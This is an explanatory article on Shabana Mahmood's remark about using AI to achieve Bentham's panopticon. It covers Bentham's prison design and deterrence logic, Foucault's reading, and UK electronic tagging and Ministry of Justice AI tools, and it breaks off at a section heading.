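# Shabana Mahmood's panopticon remarks and the reaction to them

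## What Mahmood said to Tony Blair

On stage at a Christmas party on 10 December 2025, Shabana Mahmood, the British Home Secretary, told the former prime minister Tony Blair about her "ultimate vision" in her previous job as justice secretary. She said she had wanted to use artificial intelligence to achieve what Jeremy Bentham attempted with his panopticon, an 18th-century design for a prison in which an unseen inspector could watch any inmate at any moment. Hardly anyone outside the room noticed the remark until The Telegraph reported it on 18 January 2026, days before Mahmood published a white paper (a government document that sets out planned policy) on police reform. Critics then read the remark as a wish to watch the whole population.

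### Her two posts

Mahmood trained as a barrister and has represented Birmingham Ladywood in the House of Commons since 2010. She became justice secretary in July 2024, when Labour took office under Keir Starmer, and home secretary on 5 September 2025. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, kept her in that post.

Two departments share responsibility for crime in England and Wales. The Home Secretary is responsible for the police, immigration and domestic security. The Justice Secretary is responsible for the courts, the prisons and the probation service, which supervises offenders outside prison. The split roughly follows the course of a criminal case. The police deal with anyone, including victims, witnesses, suspects and people who happen to walk past a camera. By the time someone reaches a prison cell or a probation officer, a court has usually convicted them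 and taken away part of their liberty, and supervision is part of the sentence. But prisons also hold people awaiting trial, and a court can order an electronic tag as a condition of bail.

It matters which job Mahmood had in mind. Watching prisoners at all times would extend what prisons already do, but if the police watched the public that way, they would be watching millions of people whom no court has convicted. Mahmood spoke about both departments in quick succession, and some of her critics treated them as one. The blog Naked Capitalism (2026), for instance, described her as nominally in charge of the police, the justice system and MI5, the domestic security service, although she had handed prisons and probation to her successor as justice secretary, David Lammy, three months before the party.

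A shortage of prison places had dominated her time as justice secretary. Within about a week of her appointment, she warned that the prisons were on the "point of collapse" and announced that some prisoners would leave after serving 40 per cent of their sentences instead of 50. She later proposed greatly expanding GPS tagging to create "virtual prisons" for offenders serving their punishment in the community, according to the Telegraph report that Naked Capitalism quotes.

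### The evening

The host was the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a not-for-profit organisation that Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded and still chairs. It advises political leaders around the world on strategy, policy and delivery, and describes technology as "an enabler of all three", so enthusiasm for AI in government was unsurprising at its party. The World Economic Forum's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* lists digital transformation, health, energy and security among TBI's fields. TBI is large for a policy institute. InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a profile on a partisan American website, puts its 2024 revenue at $161.3 million and its spending at $163.0 million. Naked Capitalism names Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, as TBI's largest donor.

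The party took place on a Wednesday night at the Old War Office in Whitehall, now a Raffles hotel. The conversation lasted 23 minutes, by the count of Eaton (2025), in *Why Tony Blair is watching Shabana Mahmood*, who saw ministers in the audience, Pat McFadden among them, along with friends of Mahmood's from Blue Labour, the party's more socially conservative wing. Angela Rayner, a former deputy prime minister, had been the guest the year before. It was a friendly room. Rentoul (2025), in *Everyone can see Shabana Mahmood is the heir to Blair. Even Tony*, called the company "ultra-Blairite" and reported that it cheered Mahmood at the end. (Rentoul, an admirer of Blair's, also called him "a terrible interviewer".)

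The conversation appears to have taken place on 10 December 2025, though later accounts have often moved it to January. Baroness Fox of Buckley, raising the remark in the House of Lords on 20 January 2026, placed the interview "last week", according to the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). But Eaton's article, dated 11 December 2025, places the event "last night". Mahmood also told the audience that she was 96 days into the job, according to Eastern Eye's *Shabana Mahmood says religion drives her public service*, and 96 days from 5 September is 10 December.

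Much of the conversation was about her faith. In 2003 Blair's communications chief, Alastair Campbell, had cut off a question about religion by saying "We don't do God". Mahmood asked whether Campbell was in the room and told Blair, "You and I can do God". She said that life is a test, that people are accountable to God for how they use the privileges of their birth, and that this belief had called her to public service.

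On immigration, Blair said she had impressed him by articulating "a political philosophy". LabourList's *‘No racist is going to make me feel I don’t belong’* gives the fullest account of her argument that prejudice grows where people see others flouting the rules, and that the British prize "fairness and contribution" above almost anything else. She had rejected advice from some people to leave legal migration alone, and from others to worry only about the small boats crossing the Channel, and treated immigration as one system. She credited her constituents for much of what she knew about abuses. Maddox's *Tony Blair gives Shabana Mahmood stamp of approval amid Labour leadership speculation* reports that she described tip-offs about "dodgy" care companies that brought in workers who then did no care work.

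The two also discussed their experiences of fighting the left of their own party. Blair talked about Militant, a far-left group that Labour's leaders fought in the 1980s. Mahmood described herself as part of the "resistance" on Labour's governing body, the National Executive Committee, when Jeremy Corbyn was leader.

Her remarks about reform in general are more relevant to the panopticon. Blair asked how she found time for long-term thinking in a department where, as she put it, "a hundred landmines" turn up every day. According to LabourList, she replied that there was no point in merely rescuing a system from crisis, and that a minister had to ask what she would base it on if she were building it "from scratch" today. She gave few details of the coming police white paper, but said that every system she had run was a "go big or go home" case and that anyone who wanted to know the direction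 should look at her record. Eaton added that Mahmood was considering cutting the number of police forces in England and Wales from 43 to 12.

Eaton, Maddox, Rentoul, LabourList and Eastern Eye did not report the panopticon remark or anything else about AI. They were mostly interested in whether Mahmood might become the next Labour leader. It is therefore hard to tell when in the 23 minutes she made the remark. It would fit equally well in her answer about building systems from scratch or in the exchange about the white paper, but both are guesses.

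### The words

The Telegraph printed the fullest version of the passage in January, and Naked Capitalism reproduced it. Mahmood began by saying that AI and technology could be "transformative to the whole of the law and order space", a phrase that covers both of her departments, the police as well as the prisons.

She then turned to her previous job. "When I was in justice," she said, her "ultimate vision for that part of the criminal justice system" had been to use AI and other technology to do what Bentham had attempted with his panopticon. She used the past tense and described an aim rather than a programme with a budget and a date. The quotations that have circulated since contain no detail on how she would have carried it out.

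Mahmood then explained what Bentham had tried to do, in what became the most quoted part of the remark: "that the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". By saying "can be", she described the constant possibility of being watched, which Bentham had designed for, rather than the stronger idea of constant watching.

In policing, she continued, the government had similarly "already been rolling out live facial recognition technology", which compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist of images of people the police want to find or monitor. She saw "big space here" for using AI to "get ahead of the criminals, frankly". Speaking now in the present tense about the department she ran, she added that this was "what we're trying to do".

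The Tony Blair Institute does not appear to have published a recording or a transcript. The selection of events in its *Global events* goes from the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 to a run of meetings in February 2026, with no Christmas party in between. The wording therefore comes from press reports, very likely from a single one. *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals* (McCaffrey, 2026) gave the panopticon sentences in the same words as The Telegraph, a day later. *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power* (2026), a hostile essay from the Libertarian Alliance, also uses the same words and credits the newspaper. Several people taking notes at a party would normally differ by a word or two, so the exact match suggests that everyone copied from one text.

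There is no particular reason to doubt the quotation. The minister who answered Baroness Fox in the Lords did not dispute it, and both UnHerd (2026) and The Spectator Australia place the words at the institute's Christmas event, which fits the December accounts of the evening. Neither the question that prompted the remark nor Blair's response is known, and a newspaper may have cut a sentence from the middle. It would also help to know her tone, because the evening included so many jokes.

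### Which part of the system, and who is "you"?

The published text does not make clear what "that part of the criminal justice system" refers to. Since the phrase follows "when I was in justice", it should mean something that the Ministry of Justice oversees. The courts make little sense here. Prisons are possible, and they were Bentham's own subject, though staff already watch prisoners. Mahmood most likely meant the supervision of offenders outside prison, where she had proposed to extend surveillance with tags and "virtual prisons". But she did not mention tags in the remarks The Telegraph quoted, so this reading relies on her record and has no direct support in the remark.

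Commentators disagreed more sharply about who "you" meant. McCaffrey took it to mean offenders, while UnHerd took it to mean criminals "and by extension the general public". Scottish Legal News wrote in *Home secretary dreams of AI-powered ‘panopticon’* that Mahmood "appeared to suggest" the concept could extend to society as a whole. The Libertarian Alliance's essay treated the sentence as a plain statement of what the British state now intends to do.

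The narrow reading fits the grammar better. English speakers use "you" for anybody in the situation under discussion, as in "in prison you eat when they tell you to", and Mahmood was discussing one part of the justice system. Baroness Fox left out this context by starting her quotation at "my ultimate vision", omitting "when I was in justice", so her fellow peers heard the remark as coming from the minister for the police, with no reference to her earlier job. Still, Mahmood could easily have said "on offenders" but did not, and she was addressing party guests.

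The case for the wider reading depends mostly on the word "similarly". Mahmood may have meant only that technology can help the police too. In that case, she made a general claim about law and order and gave an example from each department, and the panopticon belongs only to the first example. Or she may have meant that she wanted for policing what she had wanted for justice. The first meaning is more natural in speech, given how the passage opens, but her choice of live facial recognition as the policing example makes the second hard to dismiss. To find the few people on a watchlist, a camera has to scan the faces of everyone who walks by, and nearly all of them are outside the justice system.

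Even "get ahead of the criminals" is ambiguous. Newspaper reports mentioned it alongside police plans for predictive policing, the use of data to estimate where crime will happen or who is likely to commit it, and *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police arrest people for crimes they have yet to commit. Mahmood may have meant predictive policing. But in the same 23 minutes, according to Maddox, she also complained that people-smuggling gangs "move really fast", so she may simply have wanted the police to have tools as good as the gangs have.

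## Bentham's panopticon and what AI changes in it

Jeremy Bentham was an English philosopher and law reformer who judged laws by how much happiness they produced. He took the idea of the panopticon from his younger brother Samuel, an engineer in Russia who was planning a round building where one person in the middle could supervise a whole workforce. In 1787, while staying in Russia, Jeremy wrote a series of letters describing how the same building might serve as a prison. He published them in 1791 as *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House* and soon added two postscripts that were longer than the letters and changed much of the plan.

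Bentham thought the building would suit any establishment that had to keep people under inspection, and he named workhouses, factories, hospitals, madhouses and schools. He worked out the prison in most detail because it was the hardest case. A prison had to combine safe custody, solitude, forced labour and instruction, so a plan that met all of these needs could meet any one of them.

### The building

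The cells form a ring around the inspector's lodge, with an empty space between them and the lodge. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and a light iron grating on the inner side, so daylight passes through and the prisoner stands out against it. The walls between cells extend a few feet beyond the gratings to stop prisoners from seeing one another. At night, lamps outside the lodge light the cells. In an example with a diameter of 100 feet, Bentham counted 48 cells to a storey, so six storeys of cells would hold 288 people.

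Hiding the inspector took more ingenuity than exposing the prisoners. Blinds cover the lodge windows, but light comes in from all sides, so prisoners could still have seen whether anyone was inside. Bentham therefore divided the lodge into quarters with partitions, leaving offset gaps instead of doors because an open door would have let light through. Tin speaking tubes run from the lodge to each cell, partly so that no prisoner could hear that the inspector was busy with somebody else.

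The historian Neil Davie, in *The glass lantern shattered*, describes how Bentham revised this arrangement in the postscripts. Bentham and his architect, Willey Reveley, decided that the lodge would be too gloomy to work in and that the blinds and partitions would get in the inspector's way. They moved the guards to three raised galleries around the lodge, hid them with blinds and black paint, and gave the governor peepholes through which he could watch guards and prisoners alike. Bentham also turned against solitary confinement, which he now considered barbarous, and put two or three prisoners in each cell. But in the new version, a guard who spotted trouble would have had to run to a staircase, cross a bridge, unlock a gate and run round another gallery, in full view of the prisoners he hoped to surprise.

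### The contractor and the visitors

Bentham devoted the whole of the second postscript to management, though most retellings cover only the architecture. The postscript's section headings, in *The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 4*, include topics as specific as diet, bedding and ventilation.

Bentham wanted a private contractor to run the prison for profit from the prisoners' work, and he meant to take the job himself. The contractor would keep the post for life unless he misbehaved. Prisoners who refused to work would have bread, water and nothing to do all day, while those who worked could earn meat and beer. The contractor could not starve prisoners, and Bentham preferred not to let him beat them, but was prepared to have noisy ones gagged. Bentham knew the job might attract cruel people, and Davie reports that he called the contractor "the cruellest of vampires".

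To give the contractor running the prison a reason to keep his prisoners alive, Bentham proposed a kind of life insurance. In his example, a prison holds 300 people, and 15 of them (one in twenty) are expected to die in an ordinary year. The government pays the contractor £10 for each expected death, or £150. At the end of the year, he pays back £10 for every prisoner who has died. He keeps £50 if ten have died and loses £50 if twenty have. Bentham remarked that each dead prisoner would be sure of "one sincere mourner at least". He later added fines of £50 for every escape and up to £25 when a former prisoner was convicted again.

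Bentham's plan included other checks besides money. The contractor had to publish his accounts on oath, including details of how he ran the prison. His subordinates worked in his sight, as the prisoners did, which Bentham offered as an answer to the question of who guards the guards. The public could also visit. In an ordinary prison, a visiting magistrate saw one cell at a time, while the keepers tidied the others and told the inmates what to say. From the panopticon's lodge, he would see everything at once, and so would anyone who came out of curiosity. Bentham called these visitors "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". *The Rationale of Punishment*, based on his manuscripts and published in English in 1830, describes other prisons as covered with "an impenetrable veil" and the panopticon as transparent.

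Bentham may have expected too much of sightseers. Davie points out that some might have enjoyed seeing prisoners ill-treated and thought they deserved it.

### Why Britain never built it

William Pitt's government took an interest in the prison in the 1790s, and in 1799 the state bought a site for it at Millbank in London. But it never gave permission to build. Britain had begun shipping convicts to New South Wales in 1788, which made a new prison much less urgent. Bentham attacked the policy for years, in pieces now collected in *Panopticon versus New South Wales and other writings on Australia*. According to figures in *The Rationale of Punishment*, a convict would have cost the state £13 10s a year in the panopticon, compared with £37 in the colony.

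A parliamentary committee under George Holford finally rejected the plan in 1811. It objected mainly to the contractor's role. He would set almost all the rules, hire and dismiss the staff, and profit from the prisoners' labour, and the committee doubted that he would give much attention to their moral and religious improvement. Its members also asked Bentham whether the officials who were supposed to report abuses would owe their jobs to the governor. Bentham replied that "doubtless they are and must be" removable by the governor, but that a frightened official could always pass the complaint to an outsider. The committee agreed that curiosity would draw visitors, but it put more faith in disinterested inspectors with formal powers.

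Bentham eventually received £23,779 in compensation. The government built a different prison at Millbank, which opened in 1816. Other countries did build circular prisons on his principle, including one at Breda in the Netherlands that dates from 1886.

### Deterrence by belief

Bentham preferred actual observation to the illusion of it, although people often describe the panopticon as a trick in which prisoners imagine an inspector who is hardly ever looking. In his first letter, he wrote that "ideal perfection" would have every person actually under observation at every instant. Since that was impossible, the next best thing was for each prisoner to have good reason to think he was being watched and no way of finding out otherwise.

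An example with invented numbers shows how much the panopticon depends on what prisoners believe. Suppose one inspector watches one of 100 cells at a time, chosen at random, so that each prisoner is watched 1 per cent of the time. A prisoner gains 5 units of whatever he values by committing an offence and loses 100 if he is caught. If he knows the true rate, his expected loss is 1 unit, which is less than the 5 he gains, so he offends. He breaks even at a rate of 5 per cent. If he believes the rate is higher than that, he behaves, even though the inspector watches him no more often than before. The blinds and partitions are there to keep his estimate above 5 per cent while the true rate stays at 1 per cent.

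Such a belief would be hard to maintain. If the true chance of being caught were 1 per cent for each offence, a prisoner would have a 90 per cent chance of getting away with ten offences in a row, and about a 60 per cent chance of getting away with fifty. Bentham recognised that prisoners would begin with slight offences and move on to worse ones, and that experience would teach them "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". They would learn even faster by comparing experiences. The walls between the cells, which Bentham valued because they prevented plots, would also have prevented this, but his later decision to let prisoners share cells made it easier.

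Bentham's remedy was to raise the true rate of observation. He noted that a person at the centre of a circle can see half the cells without moving, so he expected a rate far above 1 per cent. He also wanted the inspector's family to live in the lodge. With so little else to look at, they would watch the prisoners much as idle people in towns look out of the window, and only the inspector would need a salary. In the example, six people watching six different cells raise the rate to 6 per cent, which deters even a prisoner who has calculated the odds of being watched.

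In theory, a harsher penalty would have the same effect. With detection at 1 per cent, any punishment worse than 500 units deters. Bentham preferred certainty because he thought that prisoners who were sure of detection would seldom need punishing and that the prison could do without irons. Official opinion today also tends to favour certainty. *Reimagining the Panopticon*, a student essay by Kieran Birse in favour of a national panopticon, cites the US Department of Justice and Britain's College of Policing for the view that the certainty of being caught deters far better than the severity of the punishment.

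All this assumes that prisoners calculate, which Bentham also doubted. *The Rationale of Punishment* describes offenders as prone to "yielding to the seductions of the passing moment". He therefore relied on habit, expecting their good behaviour to become genuine if the prison enforced it for long enough.

### What automation changes

Bentham relied on prisoners believing they might be watched because there could not be enough inspectors to watch them all. Ordinary cameras did not solve this problem, since one guard with 100 screens is in much the same position as one inspector with 100 cells. Software that can interpret the pictures does solve it, at least in principle. Suppose it monitors all 100 cells continuously and detects 90 per cent of offences. The expected penalty for an offence is then 90 units against a gain of 5, and the prisoner who knows exactly how the system works has the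 most reason to behave. The governor therefore no longer needs blinds to hide whether anyone is watching, and would do better to publish the detection rate.

The more important change is that the system can record what happens. Bentham's inspector missed whatever happened while he was looking away, but a recording allows somebody to find the offence next month, or to search old footage for behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time. A prisoner under a camera can assume he is being watched, where Bentham's prisoner had to wonder, but he also has to think about who might look at the footage later and what they might want to find.

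Automation still requires staff, however, to respond to the alarms. If the software assesses each of 100 prisoners once a minute, it makes 144,000 assessments a day. Even if only one in every 1,000 wrongly raises an alarm, the guards face about 144 false alarms daily. They may start to ignore alarms, which lowers the real chance of punishment again. Or they may punish prisoners who have done nothing, which also weakens deterrence, because a prisoner gains less by behaving well if he may be punished anyway. Deterrence depends on how much offending raises his chance of punishment. In the example, the increase has to be more than 5 percentage points.

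### Foucault and the panspectron

Few people knew much about the panopticon until the French philosopher Michel Foucault made it famous, and gave it a bad name, in *Discipline & Punish* (1975, in English 1977). He was less interested in Bentham's prison than in what he thought it revealed about modern institutions. Bentham's principle, he wrote, was that power should be "visible and unverifiable". The prisoner always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is watching him. Surveillance is therefore "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action", and the prisoner ends up enforcing the rules on himself. Foucault thought the same method could work on patients, pupils and workers, and he asked whether it was surprising that prisons resemble factories, schools, barracks and hospitals.

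Bentham wanted visitors to act as a check on the governor, but Foucault thought it did not matter who was in the tower or why they had come. In his view, more observers meant more risk and anxiety for the inmate.

Historians have complained about this reading. Davie quotes Janet Semple, who wrote the first full-length study of the panopticon, as saying that Foucault reduced it to a symbol and did not even make clear that the prison was never built. Other scholars defend Bentham by pointing to his later writings on public opinion as a democratic force. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, a *Political Theory* article, finds that defence too simple as well, because it makes Bentham an unreserved believer in openness. Bentham also designed the Sotimion, a residence where unmarried pregnant women could live out of public view, because he thought exposure would harm them.

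Foucault's chapter opens with 17th-century orders for a town struck by plague, which match automated monitoring more closely than the tower does. Officials lock every family in its house. Each day one of them walks down the street, calls every resident by name to a window and asks about their health. His reports go to the magistrates, who keep a register of everyone in the town. Foucault calls this "a system of permanent registration". The residents don't have to guess whether the authorities are watching, because the official comes every day.

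After Mahmood's remark became news in January 2026, The Critic's *Big Sister is watching you?* argued that the panopticon was the wrong comparison and proposed the "panspectron", a word the philosopher Manuel DeLanda coined in a 1991 book about computers and warfare. A panspectron "compiles information about all at the same time" rather than picking out particular people to watch, and computers then select whatever is relevant. The Critic pointed out that people under a panspectron, unlike Bentham's prisoners, may not know they are being watched, so they are much less likely to change their behaviour.

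The worked example supports this. If the true rate of detection is close to 100 per cent but the offender believes it is zero, he expects no punishment, commits the offence, and the police catch him. Covert collection can solve crimes and prevent some by putting offenders in prison, but it cannot deter people who have not heard of it.

Such a system is hard to keep secret for long, though, if the authorities use it. Prosecutions reveal evidence, and people talk. The Critic itself complained that the policing of social media "intimidates the public", which suggests that the public has noticed it. Most people probably know that the state has cameras and software but have only a vague idea of what these can do, so they are left guessing, as Bentham's prisoners would have been.

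### How well Mahmood's summary fits

Mahmood's summary of Bentham in December 2025, that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times", fairly describes the effect he wanted inmates to feel. Her wish to achieve it with AI is also closer to his intention than the popular idea of the panopticon as a bluff. Bentham would have liked to watch everyone all the time, and gave up on that only because it was impossible.

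The phrase "of the state" fits less well. In Bentham's plan, the watchers were a contractor acting as governor, his family, his staff and any visitors. Mahmood's one-sentence summary also leaves out Bentham's checks on the governor: published accounts, doors open to visitors, and financial penalties when prisoners died. Bentham thought these checks made so much power tolerable, but the committee of 1811 thought the governor had too much even with them.

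AI also makes this part of the plan harder to copy. A visitor to the lodge could turn round and see the whole prison, including how the staff were treating prisoners, but in a data centre they would see only racks of computers. A government would have to create the same openness separately, perhaps with a log of every search, published error rates and outside inspectors who could examine both.

The summary also leaves out reform, which was a large part of Bentham's purpose. In Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence, Crime And Prisons*, the academic Binoy Kampmark conceded that a generous listener might think Mahmood had Bentham the prison reformer in mind. He thought it more likely that she was using Bentham's name to make a case for general surveillance more appealing. The quotation is too short to settle which she meant, although it does not mention rehabilitation.

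Bentham offers some support to both sides of the argument about who "you" meant. His list of uses for the panopticon included schools and hospitals, so he did not reserve inspection for criminals. But he always had in mind a walled building, and the people inside knew where they were. For prisoners who had served their time, *The Rationale of Punishment* describes a halfway house as a stage "between captivity and independence". Residents would choose their own work, keep what they earned and wear no uniform, and they could come and go if they left money as security. This is the closest his scheme comes to modern probation, and the description does not mention inspection.

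## AI and tracking in prisons and probation

Prisons were short of places throughout Mahmood's 14 months as justice secretary. The early-release scheme she announced in July 2024 freed 48,931 prisoners between September 2024 and October 2025, according to *Electronic monitoring* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. A further 17,482 went home under a curfew scheme whose time limit the government had doubled to a year. The state now had to supervise these people outside prison for time it had planned to hold them in cells.

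The Sentencing Act 2026 made the change permanent. The Ministry of Justice announced the bill in September 2025, the month Mahmood left the department, and Parliament passed it in January 2026. Courts should now normally suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less. From September 2026, the Act is also due to allow many prisoners to leave after a third of their sentence, usually wearing an electronic tag until the 40 per cent point. Someone with a 30-month sentence would spend ten months in prison and the next two on a tag. People convicted of more serious sexual or violent offences leave at the halfway point and wear a tag until they have served 67 per cent.

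### How tagging works

Mahmood's proposal for "virtual prisons" relied on GPS tags, which report people's movements but, unlike prison walls, cannot physically stop them. The tags' value therefore depends on how quickly somebody reads the reports and what they do about them.

Most people on a tag wear a device around the ankle. The simplest kind uses a radio signal to check whether the wearer is at home during curfew hours, and does not record where they go at other times. GPS tags track the wearer's movements all day and can show whether they have entered a forbidden area. A third kind measures alcohol in sweat. At the end of June 2026, 16,034 people had GPS devices, 8,241 had curfew devices and 5,130 had alcohol monitors, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026). Some people in immigration cases instead carry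 a device and periodically use it to confirm their identity with a biometric check.

A court, a prison, the Parole Board or the Home Office sends an order to Serco, the contractor that fits the tags. Serco then visits the person's home, aiming to make up to two attempts by midnight on the day after the order arrives. Another company, Allied Universal, supplies the tags and the monitoring system. If the wearer breaks a condition, for example by leaving home during a curfew, the tag generates an alert. Serco's staff review every alert at a 24-hour monitoring centre.

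If an alert looks like a genuine breach, Serco notifies the responsible officials and then sends them a "breach pack" of evidence. The contract gives Serco between 29 and 53 hours after the breach to send the pack, depending on the time of day it happened. In February 2026 Serco took 20 hours on average. A very small number of high-risk cases have faster arrangements. The officials can then warn the wearer, change the conditions, go back to court or, for someone on licence, recall them to prison.

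The table combines the latest official count, from the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload*, with the National Audit Office's account of who deals with breaches.

| Group | People on 30 September 2026 | Who responds to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Released from prison | 10,290 | Probation |
| Court bail | 9,060 | Police |
| Immigration bail | 4,041 | Home Office |
| Court sentence | 4,003 | Probation |
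| Highest-risk cases | 102 | Probation, police or Home Office |
| Total | 27,496 | |

Nearly half of these people are on bail. Many of those on court bail are awaiting trial and have not been convicted of the offence that led to the tag. Tagging already extends well beyond offenders, though it is often described as a punishment for them.

### The planned expansion

About 13,400 people wore tags in January 2021. The number has roughly doubled since then, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the ministry later changed its definition. In September 2025 the ministry estimated that its reforms could lead to up to 22,000 more people being tagged each year from 2027. About 13,000 of them would be leaving prison, 8,000 on court bail and 1,000 serving community orders.

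A House of Lords committee put the planned total of tagged people at around 48,000 and warned that the government had no clear strategy for reaching it, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Probation "being set up to fail" by government electronic monitoring plans*. Adding 22,000 extra people to the 26,000 who had tags in September 2025 gives about the same total. If the committee calculated its figure this way, it is probably too high, because many of the extra people will wear a tag for only a few weeks or months and will not all be tagged at once.

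Tagging costs about £4,900 per person per year, or £133 million in 2025–26, excluding the work it creates for police and courts. The government has set aside up to £175 million more for 2026 to 2029, including £105 million for the extra tagging that the Act requires and £25 million for digital systems. It has also promised the probation service up to £700 million more by 2028–29, an increase of about 45 per cent.

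The police have received no extra funding. The ministry expects them to deal with about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that end in custody, and police chiefs estimate the annual cost of the tagging changes at about £20 million.

### Late tags and too many alerts

Mahmood inherited a tagging service during a troubled change of contractor. Serco had taken over in May 2024, two months before her appointment, with 1,200 visits already overdue. By October, a month after her early-release scheme began, the backlog had reached 7,000. The National Audit Office thinks the releases probably contributed. Serco cut the backlog to below 400 by November. But in most months between August 2024 and July 2025, it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the time limits the full contract would later impose. The new service became fully operational only in October 2025, 11 months late and after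 Mahmood had moved to the Home Office.

Serco met all 14 of its contractual targets in March 2026, but one of them counts attempts to fit a tag rather than tags fitted. In February Serco made 95 per cent of its visits on time, but after two attempts only 62 per cent of the people it visited had a tag. The success rate for 2025 as a whole was 45 per cent. Some people were out when Serco called and others refused the tag. Officials also sent wrong addresses, and the prison and probation service estimates that one tagging order in four contains an error.

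As a result, nobody knew how many people were going without the monitoring that a court or prison had ordered. In March 2026 officials were reviewing about 8,900 active orders for people with no tag, 24 per cent of everyone who should have had one. Some of these orders had expired without anyone closing them, and in June the ministry cleaned up its records. Still, the service thought the true share of people going unmonitored was probably above 15 per cent, the most it treats as tolerable.

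Later evidence suggests that late fitting remained common. The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates published *Electronic monitoring in practice* on 29 October 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026) summarises the findings. In 180 cases, inspectors judged that Serco had fitted only 55 per cent of GPS and curfew tags promptly. About one person in five waited more than two weeks. In nearly one case in ten, nobody had assigned equipment even five months after monitoring should have begun. Serco replied that it tries to fit a tag to everyone who should have one and tells the authorities when it fails.

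An obvious remedy is to fit the tag before the prisoner is released. Six prisons have tried this, but the ministry has postponed the national rollout from September 2026 to January 2027.

The volume of alerts from tags is a problem. A review for the ministry estimated that tags produce between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, a very wide range. With about 28,000 people on tags, each wearer triggers between one alert every three weeks and two a week on average. Software errors cause 3 to 10 per cent of alerts. Only 10 to 50 per cent of alerts lead to a breach pack, and officials record an outcome for only about a quarter of those packs. Nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action".

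The probation service was also about 2,200 full-time staff short in March 2026, and its staff told the auditors that they often responded late to breaches or missed them. In October 2026, HM Inspectorate of Probation's one-page checklist for officers, *Electronic monitoring*, included the questions "Has the correct equipment been fitted?" and "Are all intended conditions actually being monitored?"

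### Whether tagging reduces reoffending

The best evidence on whether tagging reduces reoffending comes from evaluations that the ministry published in 2025. One used police records to compare proven reoffending over 12 months among offenders with and without curfew tags. Reoffending was about 8 percentage points lower with tags among people with suspended sentences, and about 11 points lower among people on community orders. If the tags caused these differences, courts would have to tag roughly 9 to 13 people to prevent one from reoffending within the year.

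It is hard to be sure that the tags reduced reoffending. Judges choose whom to tag, and they may choose people with a stable home and family, who are less likely to reoffend anyway. Statistical matching can correct for this only when the records contain whatever the judge considered. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure reoffending, since another ministry evaluation found smaller differences when it counted court reconvictions instead.

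GPS tags were associated with a reoffending rate about 7 percentage points lower for some crimes, such as theft and robbery. Alcohol tags had no statistically significant effect on how many people leaving prison were sent back for breaking their licence conditions.

Tagging may work better than these numbers suggest for some groups and hardly at all for others. The National Audit Office found too little evidence to tell which groups, so the ministry would have little basis for deciding whom to tag first if tags or staff ran short. There is even less evidence about what happens after the tag comes off. Bentham hoped that enforced good behaviour would become habit, but nobody has yet shown that tagging does this. In *PRT comment* (2026), the Prison Reform Trust's chief executive, Pia Sinha, says that tagging needs a focus on "rehabilitation as well as compliance".

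### The AI action plan

Tagging mostly runs on fixed rules and human review. The Ministry of Justice set out its plans for AI separately in its *AI action plan for justice* (2025), published on 31 July, about five weeks before Mahmood changed jobs. The plan is the closest thing to a written version of her "vision", although James Timpson, the prisons minister, signed the foreword. It covers three years from April 2025 and depends on funding.

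Most of the plan is about office work. The ministry wanted to give its staff AI assistants for drafting and summarising, better search tools, and software that transcribes meetings and reads forms. The plan lists image analysis among its core products, but the computer-vision pilot it describes was for reading paper court forms. The plan does not propose the most literal form of panopticon, which would use AI to analyse footage from cameras on prison landings.

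The accompanying press release, the Ministry of Justice's *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, emphasised control much more. In it, Mahmood said the tools were "already fighting violence in prisons, tracking offenders" and freeing up staff. The release also quoted Alexander Iosad of the Tony Blair Institute, who called the plan "exactly the kind of ambition we need across government". Mahmood's audience at the institute's party that December would have known this work well.

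### Predicting violence in prison

The violence predictor estimates how likely a prisoner is to become violent in custody. According to the press release, it uses factors such as age and earlier involvement in violence in prison. Officers can use the result to judge the threat on a wing and step in or move someone before a fight starts. The action plan mentions the tool only briefly and describes it as a deep learning model, which learns patterns from past data through many layers of calculation.

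Neither document gives an accuracy figure, which matters a great deal because serious violence is fairly rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prisoners will be violent in a given month, and that the tool correctly flags 40 of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the other 950. Officers then have a list of 135 names, 95 of them prisoners who would not have been violent. These numbers are invented, but any tool used to find a small group in a large one has this problem. Whether the tool is worth using depends on what happens to those 95 prisoners. A quiet word from an officer would do them little harm, but a move to a stricter wing may mean they lose a job or a place on a course.

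The predictor could also reinforce its own mistakes. Officers who watch a flagged prisoner more closely will record more of what he does, including scuffles they would have missed in another prisoner, and those records may raise his next score. If they move him and no fight follows, they cannot tell whether the move prevented one or the tool was wrong. The ministry says it continuously monitors and evaluates its models, but to find out, it would have to compare similar flagged prisoners, some of whom officers moved and some of whom they did not.

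Bentham's inspector was supposed to catch prisoners in the act, whereas the predictor leads officers to tighten supervision because of what a prisoner might do. Even a prisoner who behaves perfectly can be watched more closely because of his age and record.

### Reading seized phones

Prisoners are banned from having mobile phones, but many get hold of them and use them to deal drugs, intimidate people and run gangs. When staff seize a phone, software copies its contents, searches the messages for code words and other signs of threats, escape plans or smuggling, and flags suspicious ones for staff to read. By July 2025, trials across the prison system had covered more than 8.6 million messages from 33,000 phones, according to the Ministry of Justice.

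The ministry has not said how many of the flagged messages proved useful, or how many important ones the software missed. Slang changes quickly, and prisoners who learn that a word attracts attention can choose another. The software works only on phones that staff have already found, so it recovers past conversations rather than monitoring current ones. Threats in those messages may still be useful intelligence if they are recent, but probably not if they are months old.

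These conversations include partners, parents and friends outside prison. Some will be accomplices, but many will have done nothing wrong, and software has now searched their messages too.

### One record for each offender

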